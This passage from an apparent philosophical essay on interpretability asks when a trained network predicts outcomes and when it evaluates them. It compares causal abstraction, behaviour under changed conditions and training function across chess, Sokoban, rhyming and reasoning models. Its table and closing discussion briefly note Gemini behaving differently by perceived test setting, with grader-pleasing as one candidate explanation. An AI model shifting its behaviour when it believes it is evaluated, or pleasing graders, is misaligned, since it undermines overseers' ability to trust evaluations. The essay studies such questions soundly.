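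Orseau and colleagues reasonably reply that a goal as complicated as the behaviour it explains should get very little weight. Describing the thermostat as believing in disaster is no simpler than stating its actual rule. McGregor and colleagues accept that such readings are rarely helpful and that their framework can't yet rank them. But any ranking would again depend on the observer's choices about simplicity.

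Usefulness also can't distinguish between the three board-game programs on recorded positions, where they behave identically. A follower of Dennett could reasonably reply that "voluminous" prediction includes predicting play in positions nobody has recorded and under changed rules. But then past behaviour isn't enough to apply the standard.

### Match with the mechanism

Interpretability researchers usually want a description to match what happens inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines what a match requires. Researchers pair each variable in an algorithm with a part of the network, and each value of the variable with a set of states of that part. The network implements the algorithm if changing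 a part always has the same effect as changing the paired variable.

One example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if the two checks agree. In a small hand-built network, one unit holds the first input minus the second and another holds the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. These two units hold equal values exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they match the algorithm's first check.

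On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both checks find equal numbers and the answer is "yes". On 1, 0, 0, 0, the network's two units hold 1 and 0. Suppose we copy these values into the network's run on 1, 1, 0, 0. If we also change the algorithm's first check to "different", the algorithm answers "no", so the network has to answer "no" too. The network has to pass every test of this kind.

This standard can distinguish the board-game programs. The scoring program has numbers that match "the winning chance after B", and changing them changes its move, while the table program has no such numbers. The best argument for the standard is that engineers can use a correct match to work out what to change to get a particular effect.

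Trained networks rarely keep one variable in a few units. Researchers therefore train a mapping that re-expresses the network's activity as new variables, then test whether swapping the values of these variables has the predicted effects. The main objection is that such tests can be too easy to pass.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly and had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations. They also tried two candidate algorithms on the whole network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they propose different steps or put the same steps in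 different places.

Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger in a language model, which is far larger and trained on far more tasks.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the stronger result that any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for any output, each layer has a state that would produce it. In their experiments, complicated mappings worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With such a mapping, language models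 with random weights matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time.

The two main replies are to test the mapping on new material and to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their mapping failed, so it had apparently memorised details of the names. Geiger and colleagues don't think the definition of implementation needs to be restricted to simple mappings, because even a strange mapping gives real control over the network. But they agree that a strange mapping explains little. To predict what a network will do with new inputs, the mapping has to use states native to how the network works.

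Restricting the mapping helps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that mappings only slightly more flexible than a rotation can still mislead. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. An obvious hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one, and their mapping found a feature that seemed to do this. In 27 + 64, for example, the ones add up to 11, so switching the feature off should change the answer from 91 to 81. Interventions on the feature mostly had the expected effects.

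However, the mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the network's activity. Activity along one differed between sums with and without a carry, and the other could push the answer up or down by ten. When the researchers deleted both directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The network could have compensated for the loss, as networks sometimes do, but it probably didn't normally use the feature to add.

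This weakens some of the evidence about reasoning models more than the evidence about games. The value axis is a direction that researchers extracted from activity and then used for steering, so it could combine a sign of success with a separate push towards confident writing. In Leela, researchers used the rules of chess to choose which squares to test, so they had little freedom to fit a mapping to the result. The Sokoban account is stronger still, because researchers derived it from the network's weights and used it to correctly predict how to repair a failure on large levels.

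### Behaviour under new conditions

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their post *Discovering Agents* contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water.

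By this standard, an evaluator's output should adjust when the payoffs change. The best defence of the standard is that people who ask whether a system has a goal usually want to know whether it would adjust in this way. The standard can also expose a description that has worked only by luck. A system can be usefully described as an agent without adapting robustly to achieve goals, although *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats the two as essentially equivalent. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network plays well without any search, and that "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than its list of weights. But if someone reversed the rule for winning, the network would keep playing the same moves.

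The main difficulty is deciding what to count as part of the system. If an engineer changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent on this account. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Similarly, *Discovering Agents* counts the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces, because most policies change only with retraining.

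This test for evaluation seems too strict. The scoring program compares moves by their stored scores, yet it fails when the rule for winning changes, because it gets no information about the change. A fair test has to give the system some way to detect the new payoffs. That is easy with a chat model, which can be given a written description of them, and hard with a chess network, which receives only a position.

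The Sokoban experiments come closest to a fair test in a game. When the network chose between two half-drawn routes, the extra steps in the longer one did not affect its choice, but it found another way when a route ran into a wall. Its routes therefore respond much more to changes in which paths are possible than to differences in their length.

### Function and error

A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander use this idea of function to explain how an internal state can be wrong. In a trained network, a part's function is whatever effect led training to produce and keep it.

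The best defence of this standard is that the other standards have trouble with errors. Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent it. Suppose a network almost implements the equality algorithm but treats one unequal pair as equal. We could say that it runs the algorithm and makes a mistake, or that it perfectly runs a slightly different algorithm with an exception for that pair. Causal abstraction, read strictly, favours the second description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could still prefer the simpler algorithm, or that a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, which is what training does.

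We can therefore choose between the descriptions by asking which mismatch training would correct. In the earlier example of Leela's search, the weaker move A still received 30% of the visits. A policy output that gave A only 5% would be a better guide to which move is good, but training would push it back towards 30%, so the policy output's function is to predict the search.

By contrast, training shaped the path channels in the Sokoban network only through rewards, so a path matters only for where it leads the boxes. In Anscombe's terms, the channels are closer to the shopper's list than to the detective's.

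Whether Haiku's early "rabbit" feature is a forecast or a plan may depend on the stage of training. During next-token prediction, the text is fixed. If the poet wrote "habit", training corrects whatever led the model to expect "rabbit", so the feature is a forecast. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the line itself, and a poor choice of rhyme lowers its reward. The same feature could start as a forecast and later also work as a plan.

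One objection is that selection often leaves the function uncertain. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually flies. Selection would have favoured the same frogs whether the signal in the frog's brain means "fly" or "small dark thing", so we can't tell whether snapping at a pellet is an error. The system trained on mazes with only red doors has the same problem. Training also adjusts all the weights together, so some features may be by-products. Experiments such as Wu, Morris and Levine's myopic training can help by measuring how much a model's performance depends on one part of the training signal.

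Another objection is that function depends on history. Two networks with identical weights but different training would have different functions, although they would always produce the same outputs. Knowing the function does help predict what happens if training continues, because the two networks would then change in different ways.

### The same content, predicted or wanted

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should look for a system's *propositional attitudes*. Each attitude combines a content, such as "the line will end in 'rabbit'", with a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it or finding it 60% likely. He proposes *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system.

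Most methods used on these networks identify what a network represents. A probe can show that a network represents a box's destination, but it may not distinguish "the box will go there" from "the box should go there." An intervention can also show that the output depends on that internal state, but this is true of both goals and forecasts that guide action.

To tell whether a system is predicting an output or evaluating it, researchers need to find a mismatch and see what changes to correct it. Function identifies what training would have corrected, and tests under new conditions show what the running system corrects. These can differ because a network may have learned to keep to a plan in training but drop it in an unfamiliar situation.

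### The cases compared

The table applies the standards to the main cases. "Usefulness" here means how well a description predicts ordinary behaviour. Some entries are inferences from a system's design or training, because few researchers set out to test these standards.

| System | Usefulness | Mechanism | New conditions | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned chatbot | Evaluator, weakly | Not established | Against evaluator: rewording can reverse its scores | Part predictor, part evaluator |
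| Leela's policy output | Evaluator in most positions | Look-ahead, partly like search | Untested; would probably fail a new rule for winning | Predictor of a search |
| Sokoban network | Evaluator | Search, on a loose definition | Follows obstacles but not step costs | Guides moves towards reward |
| Haiku writing rhymes | Look-ahead | Look-ahead; no separate scores found | Forecast or goal | Forecast, later perhaps a plan |
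| Reasoning model | Search in its written text | Holds an estimate of success; use in choosing steps unproven | Untested | Unclear |
| Self-AIXI | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator, once it learns of the change | Self-model predicts; action rule evaluates |
| Gemini in staged tests | Disputed | Not examined | Varies with the perceived setting | Unclear |

Self-AIXI is the easiest case because we know from its definition which part predicts and which part compares actions. In trained networks, researchers have to discover this division, and a clear one may not exist.

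Leela's policy output is the clearest case in which different standards favor different descriptions. A human opponent can usefully describe the network as wanting to win, because that description is short and correctly predicts that the network will take a free queen. An engineer would do better to describe the policy output as a forecast of the search, which also explains why it gives some probability to a move that the search visits often but rates poorly. The two descriptions agree about most ordinary moves. They differ when the rule for winning changes, because a network that wants to win would adapt if it could detect the change.

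In ordinary games, the Sokoban network looks as if it gives short routes a higher score. This description is useful but conflicts with the network's mechanism, and with the half-drawn routes the network behaved as expected from the mechanism. So when a useful description conflicts with a well-tested mechanism, the mechanism is probably the better guide to unusual situations.

Without evidence about the mechanism, it is hard to choose between explanations of Gemini's behaviour. The preference, grader-pleasing and coherent-story explanations all fit much of it, and adding assumptions can make each fit more. An observer who judges explanations by their usefulness can count these added assumptions against them, but how heavily depends on what the observer considers simple.

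### Facts and the word "computes"

If a network is an evaluator, it computes how good each option is. "Computes" can mean that someone could calculate this quantity from the network's activity. In a stronger sense, it can mean that the network represents the quantity and that its output depends on this representation. It can also mean that training shaped part of the network to track the quantity.

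Leela evaluates in one of these senses but not another. Its value output tracks the chance of winning because training shaped it to, but its policy output doesn't depend on the value output. So it can be true both that Leela computes how good a position is and that it doesn't pick its moves by evaluating them. Gemma 3 is nearly the reverse when it chooses between tasks. Its choices depend strongly on internal scores, but nobody has shown that training shaped those scores to track how good the tasks are.

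Chalmers has elsewhere suggested testing whether a dispute is about a word by banning the word and seeing if any disagreement is left. Most of the argument about Leela disappears without the words "computes" and "evaluates". Both sides can accept that the policy output was learned from search visits, that look-ahead affects it and that caution sometimes overrides the look-ahead. They might still disagree about the factual question of how the network would play if it could detect a new rule.

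Some differences between descriptions might never show up in any experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two descriptions of a network were related in this way, we could choose the more convenient one.

In the argument about Haiku, someone who calls "rabbit" a forecast and someone who calls it a goal should expect different results when researchers replace the middle of the line, even if neither uses the word "computes".
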